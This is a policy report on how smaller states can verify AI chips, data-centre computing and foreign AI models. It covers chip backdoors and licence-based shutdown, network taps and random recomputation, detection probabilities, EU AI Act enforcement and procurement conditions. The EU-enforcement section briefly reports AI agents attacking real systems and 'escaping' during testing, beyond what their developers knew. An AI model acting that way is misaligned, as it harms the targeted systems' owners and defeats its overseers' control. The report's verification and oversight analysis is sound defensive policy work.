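On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained "backdoors", meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to include tracking features, which were meant to prevent smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off-switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips, so the episode is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. It does show that a buyer can see a proposed anti-smuggling feature as a threat.

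The worry is reasonable even if no backdoor exists. A location check becomes an off-switch if the chip stops working when the check fails. Ansari describes proposals for this, called region locking, and for chips that need a regularly renewed licence. Under one licensing proposal, a chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. Ansari thinks these mechanisms need more research, but that the main objection to remote shut-off is political. Whoever could withhold the licence would have power over every country that used the chips.

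The United States is close to requiring some kind of check by law. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic visits to the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that visits need to be random or at very short notice to be of much use.

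By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act, with few changes, in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had not endorsed the measure in November.

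The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March its American trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

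Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. In the week of the congressional deal, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits. A middle power whose companies rent from a neocloud may therefore get American location checks through a commercial contract, whatever happens to the bill. If the Commerce Department chooses site visits instead, American auditors will probably need cooperation from the host government, which could reasonably ask for a copy of their findings.

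### What a buyer can check

Opening a chip does not settle whether it contains anything hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip. The techniques that might do so destroy the chip. A buyer could use them on a few chips from each shipment, but would need the manufacturer's design for comparison. Even then, matching the design to a scan of the chip is an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

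The buyer has a better chance of controlling what surrounds the chip. A remote command has to arrive over a connection, and a government that owns the data centre decides which connections exist. It can run its most sensitive work on machines with no outside link and record all traffic to and from the others. An unexpected message to the manufacturer would show up in the records, although encryption could hide its contents.

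Cutting the connection does not help if a chip needs regular licence renewals, because isolation would trigger the shutdown. The buyer can check for this requirement by running a sample of chips without outside contact for several months before relying on the rest. This test would reveal a monthly licence, but not a timer set for three years. As with behaviour planted in a model, the buyer can't prove that a chip has no hidden shutdown mechanism, but it can limit the damage by keeping chips from a second supplier for essential services.

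### What a host state can learn from outside the machines

Host states have a new reason to know who is using the data centres on their territory. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence to start using chips already on site for this purpose, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If Washington accused an operator in Malaysia of breaking the rule, the Malaysian government would want evidence beyond the operator's denial.

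The easiest information to get is the billing records that operators already keep, which show who rented the chips, how many, for how long, and how they were connected. Ansari considers these records usable now. Requiring operators to identify their customers, as banks must, would make the records more useful, though a customer can spread its work over several operators.

Electricity meters also help detect large training runs, which draw high power steadily for weeks. In one set of experiments that Ansari cites, software that combined power use with network and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those experiments were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who are. Nor has anyone published how often power readings alone raise a false alarm.

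A host state could also limit what its tenants can do. Training a large model needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, while answering users' questions needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The tenant could then serve hospitals but could not efficiently combine the groups for one large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the tenant's code. The limit may become less effective as training over slow connections improves. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones.

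### Checking a tenant's account of its work

Suppose the tenant says it only answers questions from hospitals, and the host state wants more evidence than bills and meter readings. The state could ask the tenant to declare every job it runs, then check a random sample. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya, describes such a scheme for two rival governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian non-profit that published it, favours international limits on advanced AI, so it has a reason to want the scheme to work, but Cankaya openly acknowledges the problems that remain unsolved.

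The check starts with an inventory. Inspectors count the chips, record their serial numbers and install cameras so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed. The count determines how many chip-hours the tenant has to account for. A site with 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the tenant has to explain any that are missing from its declarations. The inventory does not cover chips in undeclared buildings.

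The tenant keeps a full record of its work and gives the host state only a hash of each part, like the fingerprint used to check a downloaded model. The hashes hide the contents, but a changed part would no longer match its hash, so the tenant cannot secretly change the record after learning which parts the host state will check.

A log can be false before it is sealed, so the host state needs its own evidence of what happened. It uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves the monitored machines. Both sides receive the hashes, and the tenant recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the taps are not sending out its secrets. If the tenant leaves a job out of the log, no logged job will account for that traffic.

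What the taps miss depends on where they are. Cankaya (2026), in *Research Note*, estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device of this kind for sites with 100,000 chips or more. It would make it hard to get the results of a hidden job out, but could not directly prevent the job. Taps between the chips inside the building would reveal more, but Cankaya estimates that they would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's price. They would also probably have to sample the traffic because of its volume. Taps on the cables between racks would still miss traffic within a rack.

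Next, the host state picks some of the hashes at random. The tenant must produce the matching records inside a sealed room at the data centre, where machines belonging to each side run the declared job again, a step called recomputation. If the tenant declared that a certain model answered a certain question, the machines put the same question to the same model and compare the answers. Reproducing the answer does not show that the job was permitted, so the machines also check which model the tenant used and for what purpose.

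AI chips do not always give identical answers when they repeat a calculation, because they may round numbers in a different order. A tenant could therefore blame any mismatch on rounding, which could have undermined the whole method of checking work by repeating it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead measures how well the declared job predicts each word of the output, so it does not require a perfect match. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry results from an undeclared job.

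Finally, the machines issue a short report, which might show only that the selected hashes passed if everything matches. The report is released only if both sides' machines agree on it, and the records stay in the building. A missing record counts as a failure by the tenant, but a job that gives a different answer leads to an investigation, because a false declaration and a technical fault can look the same.

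This scheme assumes that each side has machines it can trust, which are difficult for a middle power to get. Cankaya would have each government distrust any chip made abroad. Most middle powers cannot make chips that are fast enough to rerun frontier models, so a host state might have to check an American tenant with American chips. Harack and colleagues note that taps and other simple devices can use older kinds of chip, which more countries can make or inspect. For the recomputation, a host state could run the same job on American and Chinese chips and investigate if the results differed, as the two suppliers are unlikely to cooperate in deceiving it.

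A host state also has an easier task, because it is usually checking a company that wants to keep its permit, whereas Cankaya designed the scheme to resist an entire government. If the company cooperates, an inventory, billing records and taps on the external network links may be enough.

### How much work to recheck

Suppose the host state splits the tenant's work into equal segments and checks each one with probability *f*. If a violation covers *k* segments, the chance that the host state misses all of them is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching it is therefore:

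1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* at 1 percent, a violation covering 300 segments has about a 95 percent chance of being detected, but one covering 30 segments has only about a 26 percent chance. To detect the smaller violation 95 percent of the time, the host state would have to check about 9.5 percent of segments.

If one segment is an hour's work by 100 chips, a site with 10,000 chips produces 2,400 segments a day, and 300 segments equal three hours of work by the whole site. A training run above the frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million hours on H100 chips, assuming that each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is 700,000 segments, or nearly ten months of the site's entire capacity. Checking one segment in 100,000 would catch such a run 99.9 percent of the time.

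How much a host state needs to check depends on what it is worried about. To detect frontier training, it needs to recheck only a tiny sample of the work. To catch a tenant that spends 20 minutes helping with a cyberattack, it would have to recheck a large share of the work, and it would probably do better to protect the likely targets.

The formula assumes that the tenant cannot predict which segments the host state will choose and that recomputation always exposes a violation. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the 300-segment violation falls from 95 to 78 percent. The formula also covers only work done on chips in the inventory.

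Checking 1 percent of the work needs about 1 percent of the site's computing power, or 100 chips in this example. False alarms may be a bigger problem. At 24 checks a day, if one honest segment in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault, the host state will get a false alarm about every six weeks. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as cheating would destroy an agreement, but if everyone gets used to accepting technical faults as an explanation, a cheat could claim one too. The two sides need to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, but the paper does not specify a procedure.

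### Watching AI development abroad

A state with no access to a foreign data centre can still learn roughly how big it is. Satellites can photograph the building work and the power lines, and infrared images show the heat the site gives off. An analyst can estimate the number of chips from the power supply. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and the cooling is included, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about six weeks.

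But the images would look the same if the 70,000 chips were being used to answer customers' questions or model the climate. Satellites may also miss the data centres that matter most. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to become better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites, and a country that had promised not to train large models would have a reason to hide one this way. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

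Chips can be tracked because so few places make them. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories able to make reasonably advanced chips in 2023. Customs records show unusual flows through third countries, and a registry could track each chip by serial number until it is destroyed. Some middle powers have better information about chip production than anyone else. The Netherlands and Japan know which factories bought their chipmaking machines, and Taiwan knows how many chips it made. Supply records cannot show how a chip is used once it arrives, and they are least reliable for smuggled chips. They will also become less useful if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

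People who work on a project can report things that satellites can't show, such as its purpose. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A middle power could offer similar payments, along with protection and a right to stay. Whistleblower programmes are cheap and need no new technology, but nobody can know how often they will work. A project with a few loyal staff may never produce a whistleblower, and silence from a large project might mean that there is nothing to report or that people are afraid.

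Inspectors could see far more, and Ansari rates inspection as usable now. But inspectors need the other country's permission, and they learn little about what happens between visits. A middle power acting alone has almost no way to get that permission from the United States or China. Without permission, it can estimate how much computing power another country has, but it can't reliably tell what that power is used for.

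### If the other country agrees to checks

A country that agrees to outside checks will still want to protect its models and military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre, which both sides would build, maintain and guard together. It would run checks on secret data without letting either side see it.

The country under inspection would train and run its models in its own data centres, which would produce sealed fingerprints of the data and code. It would then send selected encrypted data to the neutral centre. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and run the inspecting country's tests, which could also be secret. Only the results would leave the centre. The fingerprints could come from security features built into some of today's AI chips or from new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues suggest using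 both, so that a flaw in one would not invalidate the whole check.

The neutral centre has two weaknesses. Both sides have to trust its chips, which they would probably have to buy from a company in one of the rival countries. The host government could also seize the centre if the agreement broke down. A middle power might be an acceptable host for a centre shared by the United States and China.

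Cankaya rejects the idea of chips that two rivals can both trust. In this version, secret data never leaves the inspected site, even in encrypted form, and each side brings its own machines to a sealed room there. That removes the need to find a neutral location, but every site needs a secure room and guards. The neutral centre would probably suit an agreement covering many data centres, while sealed rooms would suit countries that refuse to let their data leave the site.

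Baker and colleagues put less weight on any single method. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation by itself:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure things like power use, combined with recomputation
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, the six together would catch it more than 98 percent of the time. But some layers are likely to fail together. A project that limits its secret to a few trusted people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work at once. A data centre missing from the inventory has no taps or sensors. If the six layers behaved like only three independent ones, the chance of detection would fall to about 88 percent, still much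 better than the 50 percent from one layer, and a cheat would have to account for all six.

### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Intrusiveness | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and trade records | Usable now | Low | None | What the chips are doing |
| Billing records and power meters | Usable now with a cooperative operator | Low | Low | The purpose of well-disguised work |
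| Inventory and inspection | Usable now | Mostly staff | High | Undeclared sites; work between visits |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now | Low | Moderate | Secrets that nobody reports |
| Location checks on chips | Near term | Under $1 million for the servers | Low | What the chip is computing |
| Taps on outside links | Early pilots | Under 0.01% of the site's cost | Moderate | Work whose results stay inside |
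| Taps between chips | Needs research | About 0.2–1.5% of the site's cost | High | Traffic that bypasses the tapped cables |
| Random recomputation | Early pilots | About 1% more computing to check 1% | High, unless the secrecy measures work | Most small violations |
| New meters inside chips | Years away | Uncertain | High | Work on older chips |

Researchers broadly agree that a government can count chips and inspect buildings now, but cannot yet reliably prove what a large data centre has computed if the operator wants to deceive it. Harack and colleagues say that agreements to regulate data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think people could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

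Researchers disagree about which technology to pursue. Baker and colleagues expect security features inside chips to give the most precise results eventually. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop new features and another 4 years before enough data centres have them. Cankaya would instead add devices to existing data centres within weeks or months. Harack and colleagues also think such devices could be ready after several months of focused work, but warn that the cost and time of installing them at scale are unknown. Add-on devices suit a middle power better, because it can't make Nvidia redesign a chip but can put a tap on a cable in its own territory.

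Researchers also disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, and Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on them. The more cautious view seems right, because nobody has tested these programmes on a secret AI project, but they could start years before the technical methods are ready.

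The best evidence on taps and recomputation will come from trials, which have only just begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the hardware engineering firm is building a pilot that combines the two methods on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running a testbed with H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both companies would benefit if governments adopted this technology, so the hostile tests are more informative than the companies' descriptions. A rack holds a few dozen chips, and a frontier data centre can hold more than 100,000. Success on one rack would show that the method can work, but not that a government could install it throughout such a site or keep it secure against a determined state.

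## What one country can do on its own

A government may know how to test a model or inspect a data centre but have no right to do so. A state acting alone has six main options, which differ in cost, how much access they give, and how easily the supplier or its government can withdraw that access.

| Option | Main cost | Access it gives | What the supplier or its government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
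| National testing institute | Specialists' salaries | Full for open-weight models, by invitation for closed ones | Refuse, delay or limit access |
| Legal duty to submit to tests | A law, a regulator and court cases | Compulsory, for models on the market | Leave the market; retaliate over trade |
| Conditions in public contracts | Higher prices, fewer bidders | Whatever the contract grants | Decline to bid |
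| Conditions on data centres | Some lost investment | Records and inspections at domestic sites | Build elsewhere; withhold chips |
| Negotiated access agreement | Energy, land, money or concessions | Agreed models for an agreed period | Suspend the agreement |
| Verification industry | About £10 million to start | None directly | Buy the company; never buy the product |

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

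Few governments have used the stronger options. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They kept only documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to risks specific to it. That left 101 documents with 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded an absence when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the results for each country.

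Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding rules of their own. They include France and Germany, where EU law applies, and apparently the UAE, whose only binding provisions cover a financial free zone in Dubai.

Binding rules on evaluation are rarer still. There are six, and only two, in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The study's abstract mentions only the EU. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The dataset lists neither binding rules nor an evaluation body for Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or the UAE outside the free zone.

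These counts are based on documents rather than practice, and they leave out defence and national security. They probably understate what happens in Japan, which has no binding rules on general-purpose AI. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there read ministry guidance as "obey". The study may also make the EU look better than it is, because the researchers based their categories partly on EU law.

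### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, access the models to evaluate them, and order changes. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

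The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, though the developer can argue for an exception. Under European Commission guidance, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also test the model adversarially and report serious incidents.

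It is less clear whether outsiders have to do any of the testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said developers of very capable models must use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Schwab and colleagues think the rules don't require this. Virkkunen may have been thinking of the code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed and can use to show they comply with the Act.

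### What the EU has enforced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so it may have seen the letters.

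One set of requests went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, external evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Under Article 91 of the Act, each request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

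The office then faced a harder case in the incidents where AI agents attacked real systems. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. In early November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. She told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

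On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. It had not fined anyone over the incidents.

The companies may have a good defence. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, with some saying that it covers models on the market but not those still in testing, when many of the incidents happened. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide, and if the companies win,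 Europe's strongest powers will not cover some of the most worrying behaviour of 2026.

So far the Commission has mostly asked companies about themselves, though four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That would take more people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

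The office must also expect a response from the US government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions further.

### Whether a smaller market could do the same

A developer will stay in a country as long as it earns more there than the rules cost it. Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes €30 million a year in profit in a country of five million people. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be €600 million, equal to twenty years of that profit. The developer would rather leave than pay, and both sides know it. A small state should therefore set fines as a share of local sales, or threaten to exclude the developer from public contracts.

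The burden of complying depends mostly on how far the country's rules differ from those the developer already follows. Sending a regulator the documents prepared for the EU takes very little work. A separate four-week test before every release would be a much greater burden, and the developer might refuse it even in a country whose market it wanted to keep, because other countries would ask for the same.

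Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether EU rules help people elsewhere. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation only in Europe, so other countries gain little. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a less safe version for each market would cost too much. Both could be right, in which case a small state would get the safety measures without making its own rules but would have to ask for the information. A legal duty to hand over what the developer has already given the EU is probably the most the state could impose without much risk of the developer withdrawing the product.

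There is little evidence from smaller markets to test this. South Korea has binding duties, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's heaviest duties but not Korea's. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require evaluations, but none had passed by 30 July. Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

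A duty to report incidents would be easier to impose than a duty to submit to tests, because the developer does not have to hand over a model or delay a release. Britain is considering a reporting duty, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Such a duty needs to specify what the developer must report, to whom, by when, and the penalty for not reporting. Only three provisions in the twenty jurisdictions include both a deadline and a penalty. With a three-day deadline, Australia could have learned of the Medicare intrusion about four weeks earlier.

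### Six institutes without legal powers

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India all have national AI institutes. None of them can make a developer hand over or change a model, so each one's influence depends on what the rest of its government does.

| Country | Binding duty on developers to evaluate models | What gives testing some force | Recent work or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
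| Canada | No | A voluntary code that major frontier developers have not signed | A 2026 strategy promises to expand the institute |
| Japan | No | Conditions for selling AI to the government | Published a test of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 |
| South Korea | Yes, for the largest models | The Framework Act | Consulted on a further notice for developers above the threshold |
| Singapore | No | Published test methods that companies may use | The government has promised to test frontier models itself |
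| Australia | No | Rules for government agencies, mainly in New South Wales | Signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026 |
| India | No | Guidelines, and proposals for audits in finance | Plans an incident database with no penalties for reporting |

Schwab and colleagues did not record whether the institutes had enough money or staff, so their data do not distinguish an institute with thirty good testers from one with none.

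Japan gets the most out of an institute without legal powers, because government buyers can refuse a product that fails the required checks. Singapore's methods name specific attacks to try, which makes them useful to any country that wants to start testing, but a company can ignore them. Canada is building its capacity to test, but an expert interviewed for the study did not expect the government to follow with a general AI law.

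To test closed models, all six countries need the developer's cooperation, and perhaps Washington's, as Britain found in September. A new institute in a small country would have less to offer in return than Britain does. It should expect to spend its first years testing open-weight models and products its own government buys, and reading other institutes' results.

### Putting the conditions in the contract

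A government can attach conditions to its own purchases without a new law. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The guideline applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, so a company can avoid the checks by not bidding.

Trade law limits what a buyer can ask for. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and EU rules restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers. A contract that requires every bidder to provide the same evidence should be easier to defend than one that favours domestic companies. Schwab and colleagues found no document in their sample that favours domestic suppliers.

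Brookings wants buyers to go further and commit a fixed share of their spending in fields such as telecommunications and defence, using the security exceptions in trade law. It expects Washington to respond to such a joint effort, perhaps with licence conditions on advanced chips or pressure through security relationships. Using a contract clause to ask an American company for its test results gives Washington much less reason to retaliate.

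Defence ministries have more legal freedom in what they ask of suppliers, and more reason to use it. They can ask for a copy of the model on their own machines, a version that stays fixed until they have tested its replacement, and the right to test with classified material. The supplier may need its own government's approval to agree, and a small armed force may not spend enough to justify a special version. The ministry should find out whether either problem applies before it builds the model into its weapons or planning.

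Regulators can reach private buyers in a similar way. In 2026, the UAE's central bank issued guidance that calls for qualified external reviewers to assess the cybersecurity of banks' outside AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. This is a cheap way to check the AI that banks use, but it doesn't cover hospitals or schools.

### Data centres and access agreements

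A host state has the most to offer before construction starts, when the operator still needs land, electricity and permits. Once the building is finished, the operator cannot easily leave, so the state could impose new conditions, but doing so would frighten off the next investor. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, makes a similar point about leverage in general, which a country may be able to use or threaten to use only once before suppliers turn elsewhere.

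The permit should therefore require an inventory of chips, access to customer records, and devices that record traffic on the outside network links. The devices would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price, or under €100,000 for a €1 billion data centre. The operator is more likely to object that its customers want secrecy than to object to the cost, and may choose a neighbouring country with no such requirements. If the operator needs American chips, Washington can also stop the project by refusing an export licence. Even if the state gets everything it asks for, it learns only what the chips at that site are doing, and nothing about foreign models running elsewhere.

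The Stanford memo suggests an access agreement, in which the United States could guarantee access to frontier AI models in return for safety and security commitments. This looks most practical for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. According to the memo, it is unclear what other countries could offer, and many governments do not trust American assurances.

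If a state does get an agreement, the agreement should include the right to measure what the state receives and a list of the circumstances in which either side may suspend supply, though neither clause would have kept Fable 5 running in June.

### Verification as an export industry

A country could also try to make the equipment and software that others need for verification. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* argues that Britain should start now because almost nobody else has. It estimates that about 15 engineers work full-time on the technology worldwide, that total spending so far is below £15 million, and that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Its author, tomsmilton, runs Amodo, the company building a trial system on one rack of chips, and admits to "talking our own book".

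Entering the market costs little, but spending may be low because there are no customers yet. Brookings puts capital spending by five American companies in 2026 at over $700 billion, which gives a rough idea of the possible market. If all of that went into data centres with monitoring devices on their outside links, the devices would bring in at most about $70 million a year. Devices between the chips could bring in $1.4 billion to $10.5 billion, but they need more research, and nobody will install them unless a law or treaty requires it.

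Foreign buyers would also have the same worry about British monitoring devices that China had about Nvidia's chips. An exporter would probably have to publish its designs and let customers inspect the factory, which would make the product easier to copy.

The company could also be sold. Accenture bought Faculty, a British AI firm that worked with the UK AI Security Institute, for about $1 billion in January 2026. A government that pays to create a verification company should keep the power to block a foreign takeover.

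This option produces engineers who understand the methods, and a government would need them in any negotiation over inspections. That is a better reason to spend £10 million than the hope of large exports. The option doesn't give the country direct access to anyone's model or data centre.

### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers that want some control over AI. A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, align with one superpower in return for access, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge by combining several suppliers with some domestic capacity.

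Building a verification industry is one way for a country to specialise, but it brings little influence until others have to buy the industry's products. The Netherlands has influence through ASML because chipmakers need its machines to make the most advanced chips, whereas data centres can run without monitoring devices.

Access agreements are mainly a tool for countries that align with a foreign partner. The UAE used its money and energy resources to get American models and infrastructure on good terms. Chatham House warns that an aligned country has few options if its partner's priorities change, and recommends that such a country keep the ability to monitor and evaluate foreign AI. Aligned countries may need their own testers most, because they have the fewest alternatives if something goes wrong.

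The EU's powers depend on its members acting together, and Belgium or Portugal could not have imposed them alone. A country that hedges between suppliers needs tests to compare them and contracts that let it switch. Japan uses American chips and cloud services but pays for Japanese-language models for government work. Hedging also takes skilled staff and may make the United States, China and Europe all suspicious.

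Brookings recommends keeping alternatives at selected points in the supply chain instead of trying to own all of it. Testing can help a government choose those points. If a downloaded model translates letters for a tax office as well as a frontier model does, the office already has a substitute. If no other model comes close to the frontier model at finding flaws in the power grid's software, the government should spend its money and diplomatic effort on securing access to the frontier model.

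### What a small state should buy first

A hypothetical non-EU country of three million people has no institute, hosts no large data centre, and can spend €1 million a year. Its ministries use six foreign AI services. The prices below are invented but plausible.

| Item | Euros a year |
|---|---|
| Three testers and a contracts lawyer | 480,000 |
| Computing, and requests to suppliers' services | 120,000 |
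| Part-time graders who speak the country's languages | 100,000 |
| Running an open-weight model as a fallback | 200,000 |
| Outside experts when needed | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** |

A country acting alone should start by putting conditions in public contracts and hiring a small team to enforce them. The government already pays the suppliers, so it can withhold payment, and a bad test result can change what it buys. This approach requires no new law or invitation from a developer.

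The standard contract should let the team test each service before use and after every major update, and publish the results. It should also require the supplier to give notice when it changes the model, report serious incidents within three days, and hand over the safety documents it has already prepared for the EU. These terms are a small burden for an honest supplier. If a supplier refuses them, the ministry can try another or use the fallback.

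The team could then check every service weekly with the 290-question test described earlier, which had an 80 percent chance of detecting the switch to a cheaper model in that example. For six services, that is 312 checks a year, and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 16 false alarms. If the team repeated every failed check with new questions before complaining, it would expect fewer than one false alarm a year. A lasting substitution would fail both checks 64 percent of the time in a given week, so the team would have about a 95 percent chance of confirming it within three weeks.

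The same million euros would achieve less if spent on other options. A separate institute would spend part of it on management and still have to ask for access to closed models. A law with large fines would need a regulator and might drive suppliers away. An access agreement would depend on the country having something the US government wanted. A verification company might never find a customer.

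The order would change if a foreign company asked to build a large data centre next year. The government should then assign the lawyer and one of the testers to the permit first, because it can renegotiate a software contract when the contract expires but may be bound by the data centre's terms for decades.

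## How states without nuclear weapons learned to verify

A country acting alone can check the AI it buys but can learn little about what other countries are building. Sweden and Norway had the same problem with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They wanted to end nuclear testing but could not inspect American or Soviet test sites. Over about thirty years, they helped build a network that detects nuclear explosions around the world and shares the evidence with every member state. People who want international checks on AI often cite this kind of history, though some parts of it apply to AI better than others.

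### Seven inspections or three

From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air were easy to detect, but seismologists could not always tell a distant underground test from a small earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government said this would help American spies.

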